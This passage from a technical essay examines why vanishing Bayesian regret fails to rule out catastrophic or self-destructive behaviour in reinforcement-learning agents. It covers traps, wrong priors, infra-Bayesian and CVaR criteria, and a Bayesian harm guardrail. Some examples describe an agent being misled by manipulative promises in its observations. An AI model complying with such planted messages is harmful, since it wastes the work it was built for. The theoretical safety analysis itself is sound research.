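Always taking b has about a tenth of the Bayesian regret of always taking a, although it is certain to destroy the agent in one of the environments. No policy does better, because taking a first gives no evidence about b and only delays the higher expected reward. The minimum Bayesian regret is therefore 0.00099 at every discount factor γ, so no metapolicy has Bayesian regret that vanishes as γ approaches one. But a designer who only required a Bayesian regret below 0.001 at some fixed γ would accept always taking b and reject always taking a.

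If the fatal environment has weight w, always taking b has an expected value of 1−w, compared with 0.99 for a. The agent therefore takes b whenever w is below 0.01. It will accept an almost 1 per cent chance of destruction for about 1 per cent more reward.

Whether this is a good trade depends on what the prior describes. If it describes a mix of 1,000 houses with one robot in each, always taking b destroys one robot and gains a little from each of the others. If the robots all work in the same house, and nobody knows which of the 1,000 environments it is, always taking b destroys either all of them or none. Bayesian regret is the same in both cases.

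Regret also puts very different losses on one scale. A loss of 0.99 in one environment counts exactly as much as a loss of 0.01 in 99 of them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that a comparison with the best possible policy cannot separate a disappointing result from a disastrous one. They propose two other reference points. The baseline value V∅ is the expected reward if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value V⊥ is the expected reward of a very simple course of events that has no connection with what people want. In the computer game Minecraft, this could be a world of randomly chosen blocks, which would almost certainly contain none of the buildings that a player had spent months on. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

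V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1−η)V∅.

At η = 0.5, for example, the agent has fallen at least halfway from the baseline to the orthogonal value. A robot that knocks over a vase also falls below the baseline, but only by a tiny fraction of that distance.

In the example with 1,000 environments, suppose the baseline is 0.99, as if a were what happens without the agent, and the orthogonal value is 0. In the fatal environment, b gives 0, which is fully catastrophic (η = 1). But Marklund and colleagues average over the prior before comparing. Always taking b then has a value of 0.999, which is above the baseline, so it does not count as harmful. Under their definition, b counts as catastrophic in the fatal environment only if one applies the definition to each environment separately.

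### How much weight can be doomed

When Bayesian regret does go to zero, it limits the total weight of the environments in which the agent does badly. Suppose environments with a total weight of W each have a regret of at least δ. They alone contribute at least Wδ to the average, so

W ≤ BR/δ.

By Markov's inequality, if Bayesian regret is 0.001, environments with a regret of 0.5 or more have a total weight of at most 0.002. For any fixed δ > 0, the total weight of environments with a regret of δ or more goes to zero as Bayesian regret does.

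Markov's inequality also gives a level, BR/q, that regret exceeds with probability at most q. For q equal to one in a million, this level is a million times the average. *High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling* (2026) avoids this factor for a variant of posterior sampling in bandits. It bounds exponential functions of the losses instead of the losses themselves, so the result depends on q only through log(1/q), which is about 14 for one in a million. In a bandit, a bad step does not affect later ones, and regret can be high only if many steps go wrong. With a trap, one bad step is enough, and Markov's inequality may be the best bound available. In the example above, it limits the weight of environments with a regret of 0.99 to 0.00099/0.99 = 0.001, which is exactly the weight of the fatal one.

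### Environments with tiny weights

By the same reasoning, the regret in a single environment of weight w is at most BR/w, the bound used to prove Proposition 1. Under a simplicity prior such as AIXI's, w can be very small, about 2^−K for an environment with a K-bit description.

Suppose w is 2^−20, about one in a million, and Bayesian regret is (1−γ)^(1/4). To guarantee a regret of at most 0.01 in this environment, Bayesian regret must fall to 0.01 × 2^−20, or about 10^−8, which requires an effective horizon of about 10^32 steps. At a billion steps per second, that many steps would take almost four million billion years. Yet a 20-bit description is shorter than three characters of ordinary text, and each further bit multiplies the required horizon by 16.

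The table shows how the horizon needed for this guarantee depends on the weight and on how fast Bayesian regret shrinks.

| Bayesian regret | Weight 2^−10 | Weight 2^−20 | Weight 2^−40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1−γ | 10^5 steps | 10^8 steps | 10^14 steps |
| (1−γ)^(1/2) | 10^10 steps | 10^16 steps | 10^28 steps |
| (1−γ)^(1/4) | 10^20 steps | 10^32 steps | 10^56 steps |

An agent's actual regret may be low much sooner, as it was in the password game. But the bound doesn't rule out complete failure until the horizon is very long. If an environment has a weight of 2^−20 and the Bayesian regret is (1−γ)^(1/4), a regret of 1 in that environment is possible up to a horizon of about 10^24 steps. A metapolicy could ignore the environment at all shorter horizons, destroy itself there every time, and still have vanishing Bayesian regret.

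*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proves a safety guarantee that also depends on the weight of the true environment. The paper argues that this dependence is less of a problem than it seems, because a mentor could act first and the agent could start from the resulting posterior. Twenty observations that are each twice as likely in the true environment as in the others would raise a weight of 2^−20 to about one half. However, the observations have to distinguish the environments. If the mentor always took action a in the example with 1,000 environments, its rewards would be 0.99 in all of them, so the weights would not change.

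### A doomed set that keeps moving

For a countable class with positive weights, Bayesian regret goes to zero if and only if regret goes to zero in every environment. This equivalence fails for a continuous prior, where each environment has zero weight. The set of environments in which the agent fails can then shrink in total weight but keep moving, so that every environment falls into it again and again.

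To construct such a case, let each environment correspond to a number x between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior, and divide the discount factors into stages that approach 1. At stage 1, the metapolicy has a regret of 1 if x is in the lower half of the range and 0 otherwise. At stage 2, it has a regret of 1 if x is in the upper half and 0 otherwise. The interval with regret 1 then moves through the four quarters during stages 3 to 6, the eight eighths during stages 7 to 14, and so on.

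Bayesian regret equals the length of the current interval, so it goes to zero. But each sweep covers the whole range, so every environment is fatal once per sweep, and therefore at infinitely many discount factors. The environment with x = 0.3, for example, is fatal at stages 1, 4, 9 and 19, when Bayesian regret is 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16.

Even a Bayes-optimal metapolicy can behave like this. Suppose the agent can switch on the charging machine only at certain levels of charge, each slower to reach and slightly more rewarding than the one before. If the agent switches it on at level k, the machine explodes when x lies in the kth interval of the sweep. If the charging times grow fast enough, each level is Bayes-optimal for some range of discount factors, so the Bayes-optimal metapolicy moves through all the levels as γ approaches one. Its Bayesian regret vanishes, but in every environment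 it still blows up the machine at discount factors arbitrarily close to one.

This class is still learnable. Another metapolicy could choose at random among the levels of one sweep, and move to later sweeps slowly enough that the charging time remains a vanishing share of the horizon. The probability of an explosion in each environment would then be only the length of one interval. So the Bayes-optimal metapolicy fails to learn a learnable class. By Proposition 1, this cannot happen with countable classes.

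A fast enough decline in Bayesian regret limits the problem. If Bayesian regret is (1−γ)^(1/4), for example, it is 1/2 at a horizon of 16 and halves each time the horizon grows 16-fold, to 256, 4,096 and so on. These values have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the environments whose regret exceeds δ at infinitely many of these horizons have a total weight of zero. The doomed set could still sweep the whole range between these horizons. But for someone who deploys an agent with one particular discount factor, the size of the doomed set at that value matters more than which environments it contains at other values.

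### When the prior is wrong

These bounds measure the doomed environments by their prior weight, which may differ from their actual probability. In the example with 1,000 environments, suppose the fatal one occurs half the time. An agent that gives it a weight of 0.001 still takes b and gets 0.5 on average, instead of the 0.99 it could have had from a.

The designer and the agent may also have different priors. Marklund and colleagues interpret the prior as the designer's uncertainty. Some of this uncertainty is about facts of the world, and some would go away if the designer took the time to write down the environment and the goals in full. An agent that is Bayes-optimal under its own prior can have high Bayesian regret under the designer's.

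The total variation distance ε between two priors is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of environments. Normalised values lie between 0 and 1, so replacing one prior with the other changes the expected value of any fixed policy by at most ε. A policy that is Bayes-optimal under the wrong prior therefore falls at most 2ε short of the best policy under the right one, at any discount factor. In the example just given, ε is 0.499 and the shortfall is 0.49.

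Posterior sampling can be more sensitive to a wrong prior. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) proves that, over H steps, a wrong prior changes the method's expected total reward by at most order H²ε, and that this bound is the best possible in the worst case. The wrong prior can affect the draw at each of the H steps, and a different action at one step can affect the reward at all later steps. If ε is 0.001, the bound exceeds the total available reward after about 1,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

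A wrong prior can also make an agent explore too little. In an example from *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024), safe arms give a reward half the time, while each risky arm gives one with probability 3/4 or 1/4. The agent believes that a risky arm is good with probability only 1/T², where T is the number of steps. A posterior-sampling agent then has a chance of order 1/T of ever trying a risky arm. If a risky arm is good, the agent's regret is about 1/4 per step, however large T is.

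In a learnable countable class, wrong prior weights only slow the agent down, as long as they are positive and do not depend on the horizon. But if the prior leaves out the true environment, there is no guarantee. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) lists the need for a prior that contains the true environment, or an approximation to it, as one of the main difficulties of Bayesian approaches to irreversible mistakes.

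The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent whose hypotheses are all bandits, in which each observation depends only on the latest action. Action A always incurs a loss of 1 per step and action B incurs none, whatever the agent observes. The agent's policy is to take A as long as the observations alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, and to take B forever after the first exception. In any bandit, the pattern breaks after an average of at most about two steps of A, so regret is at most about 2(1−γ). But in an environment that alternates forever, which is very simple but not a bandit, the agent always takes A and has a regret of 1.

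Even Bayes-optimal agents can fail in this way. In another of the essay's examples, the observations spell out a promise in Morse code that a long run of good observations will follow if the agent keeps taking an action that slightly lowers its reward until some later step. The agent's prior gives such messages very low probability unless they are true, so the agent complies. The promised reward never comes, and a new message promises a larger one at a later date. None of the agent's hypotheses contains a trap, because each promise concerns a limited number of steps. Yet the agent can waste a fixed share of its effective horizon on these promises.

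### The trap-bandit experiment

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) simulates the effect of a wrong prior about danger. An agent chooses between two arms, which pay 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, without knowing which is which. The world can be safe or risky, and in a risky world each pull of the arm that pays more often also has a small chance of giving −1,000.

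The reported regrets are consistent with runs of 100 steps in which 1 per cent of pulls of the dangerous arm cause a catastrophe. A pull of that arm then gives about −9.3 on average, 9.6 less than the 0.3 from the other arm.

The experiment compares three agents. The first is a greedy Bayesian agent, which takes the arm with the highest expected reward under its posterior. The second is also Bayesian but uses posterior sampling. The third uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decisions under uncertainty that a single probability distribution cannot express. It has an ordinary prior about which arm is better but none about whether the world is risky, and it evaluates each arm by its expected reward in whichever case is worse. The table gives cumulative regret over a run and the catastrophe rate, which is the share of runs with at least one catastrophe.

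| Worlds that are risky | Prior probability of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | none | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | 99% | Greedy | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | 99% | Posterior sampling | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | 1% | Greedy | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | 1% | Posterior sampling | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
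| 1% | none | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | 1% | Greedy | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | 1% | Posterior sampling | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the greedy agent does exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one if its prior is right. If its prior is wrong, its median regret is over 60 times as high, and about two thirds of its runs include a catastrophe. That share is close to the 63 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls of the dangerous arm, so the agent apparently keeps pulling that arm until it learns from a catastrophe to stop. Using posterior sampling instead of greedy choice makes little difference.

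When only 1 per cent of worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent pulls the worse arm almost all the time and has a median regret of 39.6, against 0.4 for the greedy agent. The greedy agent also does better on average, as the risk-taking agent did in the example with 1,000 environments. The greedy agent loses about 600 in a risky world, but this adds only about 6 to its average regret. Percentiles can hide the danger too. The greedy agent's 95th percentile regret is 4.8, less than the expected loss from a single pull of the dangerous arm, although 1.5 per cent of its runs include a catastrophe.

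The agent can keep earning rewards after a catastrophe, so the dangerous arm is not strictly a trap. Over a long enough lifetime, a loss of 1,000 units would become a negligible share of the total reward, and an agent with the wrong prior could still have vanishing regret. But no agent can recover 1,000 units within 100 steps. The experiment therefore tests how much damage a prior that is about as wrong as possible does over a short horizon.

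### Planning for the worst case

In infra-Bayesianism, an agent that has good grounds for assigning probabilities to its hypotheses averages over them as usual. If it has no such grounds, it keeps the hypotheses as an unweighted set and chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward over the set is highest.

Suppose an agent treats the 1,000 environments in this way. The lowest value of always taking b is 0, and that of always taking a is 0.99, so it takes a. It therefore loses 0.01 per step in the 999 harmless environments. But it would make the same choice if a gave only 0.01 per step, and would then lose 0.99 per step in all the harmless environments. Adding a million more harmless environments would not change its choice. The agent gives full weight to any fatal environment in the set and ignores any outside it, so the designer still has to decide which dangers are too unlikely to include.

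Such an agent may also ignore evidence that another option is better. In another experiment, Aryal and colleagues let one arm give a reward with a probability anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities can change unpredictably at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always takes the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It does not switch even if the first arm keeps giving more reward, because an adversary could be making that arm look attractive before lowering its probability. If the first arm's probability is 0.7 and the second's is 0.4, the agent earns an average of 0.3 less per step than it could.

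The theory measures regret against a correspondingly modest benchmark. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), each arm has an unknown credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. After the agent picks an arm, an adversary picks any distribution in that arm's set. The benchmark is the best expected payoff an agent could guarantee if it knew the sets but not the adversary's choices, so an arm that pays out with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8 counts as worth 0.4. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that this is easier to compete with than the best hypothesis in hindsight. In the preceding example, always taking the second arm therefore has no regret by this measure, even when the first arm would have earned 0.3 more per step.

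This approach helps when an agent can describe only some regularities of its environment, because a hypothesis can leave the rest open. It does not solve the problem of traps, because an ordinary environment is a special case of an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, and so the two environments with swapped actions remain unlearnable. The essay on performance guarantees also points out that a policy with low regret can act badly after unexpected good luck. For example, an agent that has learned that a stove burns might find a coin and then touch the stove. Its policy can still have low regret, because a hostile environment would never have let it find the coin.

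Even a cautious agent can still have high regret if it has no safe way to gather the evidence it needs. In one result from *Learning When Not to Learn*, an agent can abstain and get nothing, or commit and get either 1 or a large loss, with no safe way to find out which. If both cases are equally likely, an agent that never commits has an expected regret of T/2 over T steps. An agent that ever commits has an expected regret of at least (LT−1)/2, where L limits how fast rewards can fall as situations become less familiar, so regret grows linearly with T whether or not the agent commits.

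### Averaging over the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over only the worst share s of outcomes, so it lies between the overall average and the worst case. It is popular where rare failures are serious. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026) gives the example of clinical trials, in which an unlucky run can give many patients an inferior treatment.

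In the example with 1,000 environments, the choice of s determines which policy looks better.

| Share of worst environments in the average | Regret of always taking b | Regret of always taking a |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.00099 | 0.00999 |
| Worst 10% | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| Worst 1% | 0.099 | 0.01 |
| Worst 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) applies CVaR to an agent's total reward and proves that the result equals the expected reward against an adversary. The adversary can change both the prior and the probabilities within each environment, but cannot make any course of events more than 1/s times as likely. With s = 1%, the adversary can raise the weight of the fatal environment from 0.001 to 0.1. The value of b then falls to 0.9, and the agent prefers a. But if the fatal environment has a weight of 2^−20, the adversary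 can raise it only to about 0.0001, and the agent still takes b. To make the agent avoid b, the designer would have to set s below about 0.0001, which requires knowing roughly how small a weight still matters.

Applying CVaR to reward has the advantage of treating bad luck the same whether it comes from the choice of environment or from chance inside it. With the two-button panel, the worst half of outcomes is hell whether or not the coin is part of the environment. CVaR of regret, however, depends on how one divides the prior, because regret itself does.

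*Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) studies the regret version for agents that start afresh after each episode. It uses the fact that if regret exceeds B with probability at most q, and never exceeds L, then its CVaR is at most B + Lq/s. For an agent that always takes b, B = 0, q = 0.001 and L = 0.99, so the bound at s = 1% is 0.099, which equals the exact value in the table.

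With resets, guarding against rarer failures raises the regret bound only slowly. Bongole and colleagues start from an existing algorithm that uses no prior and whose regret stays below the same threshold with high probability in every environment. If s is the fraction of worst outcomes averaged over, the main term of the resulting bound grows with log(1/s), even under the worst prior. Averaging over the worst millionth of outcomes therefore multiplies that term by about 14 instead of a million. Their lower bound grows with the square root of log(1/s), so for a fixed number of states the upper bound can't be improved much. The hardest environments in their proof contain a bad state that the agent can't leave until the episode ends.

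Another version, from *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also changes the benchmark. Its "Bayesian risk regret" compares the agent's action with the one that has the highest CVaR under the agent's current posterior. With s = 1% in the example, that action is a. An agent that always takes a therefore has zero regret by this measure, even where b is harmless, and it never learns that b is harmless.

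As γ approaches one, requiring the CVaR of regret (the average regret over the worst share s of outcomes) to vanish for a fixed s adds nothing to requiring Bayesian regret to vanish. Those outcomes contribute at most the whole of the Bayesian regret BR, so CVaR is at most BR/s and vanishes whenever BR does. The moving doomed set therefore passes this test too. A stricter test would have to shrink s as the horizon grows, and Bayesian regret that shrinks more slowly than s would then no longer be enough.

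## What vanishing Bayesian regret implies about catastrophe

An agent can have low Bayesian regret even if it is certain to destroy itself in some unlikely environment, but low regret still limits its overall probability of destroying itself. If Bayesian regret goes to zero as γ approaches one, and every trap action loses at least some fixed amount of value, then the probability that the agent takes a trap action within any fixed number of effective horizons also goes to zero.

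### From regret to the probability of a trap

Let V(s) be the best normalised value obtainable from state s at the discount factor in use, and let Q(s, a) be the best value for an agent that first takes action a there. The difference V(s) − Q(s, a) is the value lost by taking a. It is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. In an appendix, Kosoy proves that, in any one environment,

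regret = E[ Σ γⁿ (V(sₙ) − Q(sₙ, aₙ)) ],

where sₙ and aₙ are the agent's state and action at step n, counting from zero. Regret is therefore the expected discounted sum of the value lost at each action.

The identity follows from subtracting the agent's return from the best policy's. The best policy gets V(s₀), which equals the sum of γⁿ(V(sₙ) − γV(sₙ₊₁)) because everything except the first term cancels. The agent gets the sum of γⁿ(1−γ)rₙ. The difference is the sum of γⁿ(V(sₙ) − (1−γ)rₙ − γV(sₙ₊₁)). Given the state and the action, the expected value of (1−γ)rₙ + γV(sₙ₊₁) is Q(sₙ, aₙ) by definition.

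In a bandit where one arm always gives reward 1 and the other always gives 0, each early pull of the bad arm adds about 1−γ to regret, so a thousand bad pulls at the start add about 0.01 when γ = 0.99999. In the example with swapped actions, the wrong first action alone causes the whole loss of 1.

The identity is a form of the performance difference lemma, which *Slowly Changing Adversarial Bandit Algorithms are Efficient for Discounted MDPs* (2022) credits to Kakade and Langford. That paper uses the lemma to sum the agent's errors over the states an optimal policy would visit. Bounding the probability of a catastrophe requires Kosoy's version, which sums them over the states the agent itself reaches.

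Now suppose that every trap action, in every environment, loses at least Δ. If the agent takes its first trap action at step m or earlier, that action alone adds at least γᵐΔ to the sum, and no other term is negative. The regret in each environment is therefore at least γᵐΔ times the probability of a trap action by step m. Averaging over the prior and rearranging gives

P(trap action by step m) ≤ BR / (Δγᵐ).

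With a Bayesian regret of 0.001 and Δ = 0.5, the bound depends on time as follows, for γ close to one.

| Effective horizons since the start | Upper bound on the probability of a trap action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 5 | 30% |
| 6 | 81% |
| 7 | none (the formula exceeds 100%) |

Regret alone cannot give a better bound. If an agent acts perfectly except that it takes a trap action with loss Δ at step m with probability p, its regret is exactly pγᵐΔ.

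After k effective horizons, γᵐ is close to e^(−k), however long the horizon is. So for any fixed k, the bound goes to zero as Bayesian regret does.

In the bound, Δ must be no larger than the loss from any trap action at the actual discount factor, but Kosoy defines trap actions by their loss in the limit as γ approaches 1. In a finite MDP, the actual loss can be smaller than the limiting loss by at most (1−γ)(2D+1), where D is the steepest slope of the best value, as in the estimate for recoverable mistakes. If D is 100 and γ is 0.9999, a limiting loss of 0.5 is still an actual loss of at least about 0.48. A finite set of finite MDPs contains only finitely many trap actions, so one of them has the smallest loss. An infinite set may contain trap actions with losses of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so no single Δ works. If the set is countable and each environment has its own smallest loss, the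 average probability of a trap action still goes to zero, but there is no general formula for how fast.

### Destruction beyond the horizon

Because γᵐ shrinks exponentially as m grows, a trap far enough in the future has almost no effect on regret. Suppose an agent acts perfectly until step 1/(1−γ)² and then destroys itself. At γ = 0.99, this happens at step 10,000, after 100 effective horizons, and the loss has a weight of about 2 × 10^−44. The weight goes to zero as γ approaches one, so this metapolicy has vanishing regret even though the agent is certain to destroy itself in every environment.

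Nobody would build such an agent on purpose, but a small constant risk of a fatal action has much the same effect. If the agent takes a fatal action with probability (1−γ)² at each step, it survives for 1/(1−γ)² steps on average, and its regret is at most 1−γ. At γ = 0.9999, it survives for 100 million steps on average, and its regret is at most 0.0001.

A Bayes-optimal agent does not become careless merely because time has passed, since it weighs the future at step 10,000 the same way it did at the first step. But agents that are not Bayes-optimal can also satisfy the criterion, and for them the choice of horizon matters a great deal. For example, if a robot acts ten times a second and has an effective horizon of one day, then with a Bayesian regret of 0.001 and Δ = 0.5, the bound rules out nothing after about six days. To fit ten years of service into one effective horizon, the designer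 would need a horizon of about three billion steps and would have to show that regret is low at that horizon.

The problem disappears if γ is the actual probability that the interaction continues after each step. The agent then reaches step n with probability γⁿ, which is the same factor that discounts step n in the identity. The probability of a trap action before the interaction ends is therefore at most BR/Δ, or 0.2 per cent with the same numbers. This reading suits a device that its owner may retire at any moment, but not one that its owner means to keep running.

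### Risks that the informed optimum accepts

Suppose an agent earns 0.98 per step and can take a single gamble. With probability 0.995 its reward rises to 0.99 per step for good, and otherwise it gets nothing ever again. The gamble is worth 0.995 × 0.99, or about 0.985, so the informed optimum takes it. An agent that does the same has zero regret and a 0.5 per cent chance of ruin, and an agent that declines has a regret of 0.005. By Kosoy's definition, the gamble is not a trap action, since no better action was available. (If the 0.5 per cent expressed ignorance about the environment instead of chance within it, the benchmark would avoid the ruin and the gamble would cause regret.)

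How much risk the informed optimum accepts depends on its best safe alternative. If it can safely get a reward of v per step and ruin gives zero reward, its probability of early ruin can be at most 1−v, because otherwise playing safe would be better. For v = 0.98, this limit is 2 per cent. For v = 0.1, the limit is 90 per cent, so the optimum would accept an 89 per cent chance of ruin for an 11 per cent chance of getting 1 per step.

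With a longer horizon, the informed optimum avoids more of the risks that recur. For example, a machine might earn 1 per step without safety checks and 0.99 with them, and have a one in ten million chance of destroying itself at each unchecked step. At an effective horizon of 10,000 steps, skipping the checks has a value of about 0.999, compared with 0.99 for running them, so the informed optimum skips them. Once the horizon exceeds about 100,000 steps, it runs them. The one-time gamble stays attractive at every horizon because its risk does not accumulate.

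*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a bound with the same limitation. It bounds excess harm in terms of total regret. Excess harm is the expected harm from a learned policy minus the expected harm from the optimal one, so it leaves out any harm that the optimal policy itself does. Instead of a fixed Δ, the theorem uses a margin condition, which limits how often the best action is only slightly better than the alternatives. The more favourable the margin, the closer the rate for excess harm comes to the rate for regret.

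### Catastrophes that the reward barely registers

The bound covers only events that lower the reward the agent can still obtain. Suppose a control system earns rewards for a factory's output, and one of its actions permanently poisons a river but lowers its reward by only 0.0001 per step. Then Δ is 0.0001, and a Bayesian regret of 0.001 gives no useful limit on the probability of poisoning the river, even at the first step. For the bound to guarantee that this probability stays below 1 per cent for one effective horizon, Bayesian regret would have to be below about 3.7 × 10^−7. If poisoning the river raises output, the informed optimum does it, and an agent that refrains has positive regret.

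A destroyed agent receives no more rewards, so someone has to decide what the missing rewards are worth. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) define death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. They prove that an agent maximising its expected total reward treats death exactly like a permanent state with a reward of 0.

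Whether a reward of 0 makes death bad depends on the scale of the other rewards. Subtracting 1 from every reward normally does not change an agent's behaviour. But if death still counts as 0, an agent that received 0.3 per step while alive now receives −0.7, so death becomes the better outcome. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment and has only negative rewards will take an action that is certain to kill it whenever one is available. They tentatively suggest using this as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to be dangerous, but they add that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk.

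With rewards between 0 and 1, destruction is never better than survival, but in a poor environment the agent loses little reward by being destroyed. If the best achievable reward is 0.05 per step, it loses at most 0.05 per step. At a Bayesian regret of 0.001, the bound on the probability of destruction within one effective horizon is then about 5 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent.

The value assigned to missing rewards can also determine which policy is best. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and a program may stop producing output, so the probabilities it gives to the next observation can add up to less than one. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as a chance of death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to match the chance of death, and propose treating it as ignorance about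 what comes next. In their "perilous" environment, action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives 2, but half the time the interaction ends before that reward arrives. Successive rewards are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. Always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 if missing rewards count as 0. If the agent instead assumes that each missing reward equals the worst reward it has ever had reason to expect, which is 1, always taking action 2 is worth 4/3 and the agent prefers it.

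Setting the reward to 0 after the agent is destroyed is a choice about what matters. Some designers will want the reward to describe the state of the world, so that it continues after the agent's destruction. A robot that deliberately lets itself be destroyed to close a valve and save a chemical plant could then have zero regret, and a robot that blows up the plant and survives could have a regret close to 1.

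### Slow convergence

The criterion requires regret to go to zero but sets no rate. Kosoy's bound for agents with an advisor shrinks as t^(−1/4), where t is the effective horizon. If the probability of entering a trap shrinks at this rate, it is still 1 per cent at t = 10^8, which is almost four months at ten steps a second. Reducing it to 0.1 per cent takes a horizon 10,000 times as long.

In a bandit, a regret of 1 per cent means that the agent wastes about 1 per cent of its time, but in an environment with traps it can mean that one agent in a hundred loses everything. If Δ = 0.5, a Bayesian regret of 0.01 by itself implies only that the probability of catastrophe during the first effective horizon is at most 5.4 per cent.

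### Asymptotic safety and lifetime safety

In *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Michael Cohen asks whether designers can aim for anything stronger than safety in the long run. He generously assumes that someone has built an agent which knows what counts as evidence about the goals humanity would endorse on reflection. Some sequence of observations would presumably convince even this agent that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, so they have a positive probability of writing exactly this sequence into it. So nobody can say that the agent is safe for its whole lifetime with probability one.

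Cohen thinks the agent is presumably still asymptotically safe, because in the long run the share of flipped bits settles at a very low level that a competent learner can handle. He is also willing to accept the risk from cosmic rays. He argues that safety with probability one is impossible, which leaves open what guarantee to ask for instead.

One commenter objected to the title, arguing that the essay shows only that nobody had yet proved anything stronger. The commenter suggested a bound in which the agent is nearly optimal by time T, except with a probability that shrinks as T grows, and expected such bounds to be provable for MDPs but probably not for general environments. Kosoy answered that agents with an advisor already have more than asymptotic safety because they have a regret bound. Another commenter doubted that the probability of a fatal pattern of flipped bits approaches 1 during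 the life of the universe, though Cohen had claimed only that the probability is above zero.

A regret bound is stronger than asymptotic safety in that it counts disasters from the first step, but weaker in that it implies almost nothing about the agent's behaviour after a few effective horizons.

Faults caused by cosmic rays would add almost nothing to regret at any realistic horizon. If a fatal fault that an informed policy would avoid has a probability of 10^−20 per step, it adds about 10^−12 to regret at a horizon of 10^8 steps. But at a horizon of 10^22 steps, the fault is almost certain to occur early enough to matter. The criterion, taken literally, therefore rules out any machine with a fixed error rate of this kind, although the failure has no practical importance.

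Cohen and Hutter later proved a guarantee that covers the agent's whole lifetime in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent keeps its most probable hypotheses, taking just enough for their combined posterior weight to reach a chosen share β of the total, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. At some steps it defers to a mentor instead. For any event in a chosen complexity class, the designer can set β so that, with probability as close to one as desired, the agent never causes the event unless the mentor has already caused it. The event need not affect the reward. The guarantee does not prevent the agent from repeating an event that has already happened, and the calculations are intractable in general.

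### Bounding the probability of harm directly

A designer can also bound the probability of harm without using regret. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a guardrail that checks each action before it is taken and rejects it if it is too likely to do harm. Harm is a yes-or-no event, and each hypothesis, which they call a theory, gives the probability of harm for any action in any situation. They assume countably many theories and a positive prior weight on the true one. The designer does not have to define harm formally, but the data must contain information about it.

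Averaging the theories' predictions by posterior weight can greatly underestimate the danger when the true theory has little weight. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for a set of theories that almost certainly contains the true one, and use the highest estimate of danger from any theory in the set.

They first show that the data are unlikely to count heavily against the true theory. With probability at least 1−δ, the theory's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. This is because, when the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its weight does not increase on average. A positive quantity with this property has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its initial value.

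Survival is a case where the evidence does mislead the agent. Martin and colleagues observe that a Bayesian agent that keeps surviving a real risk becomes more and more confident that there is none, because the only evidence to the contrary would be its own death. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two theories, one with a 1 per cent risk of death per step and the other with no risk. After surviving 500 steps, it gives the risky theory a weight of about 0.0065, which is 1.3 per cent of the prior weight. If the risky theory is true, the agent has a 0.66 per cent chance of surviving that long, which is below the bound of 1.3 per cent.

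The set is built by ranking the theories from most to least probable and keeping each one whose weight is at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all those above it. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1−δ the true theory stays in the set at all times. While it is in the set, the true probability of harm from any action is at most the highest probability that any theory in the set assigns to that harm.

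A simpler version for independent, identically distributed data needs only one theory, the one with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. After enough data, this theory's prediction is at least as high as the true probability of harm. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and an agent's own actions usually change the data it receives.

In the example with 1,000 equally likely environments, suppose δ is 1 per cent. Then α must be below 0.00001, and the set contains all 1,000 environments. Since action b is fatal in one of them, and taking action a never changes the weights, the guardrail blocks b forever, even in the 999 environments where b is harmless.

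This kind of bound does not weaken with time, and it covers risks that the informed optimum would accept. But it applies to one action at a time, so to protect an agent over its whole life, the guardrail would have to keep the total risk it accepts small.

#### The exploding bandit

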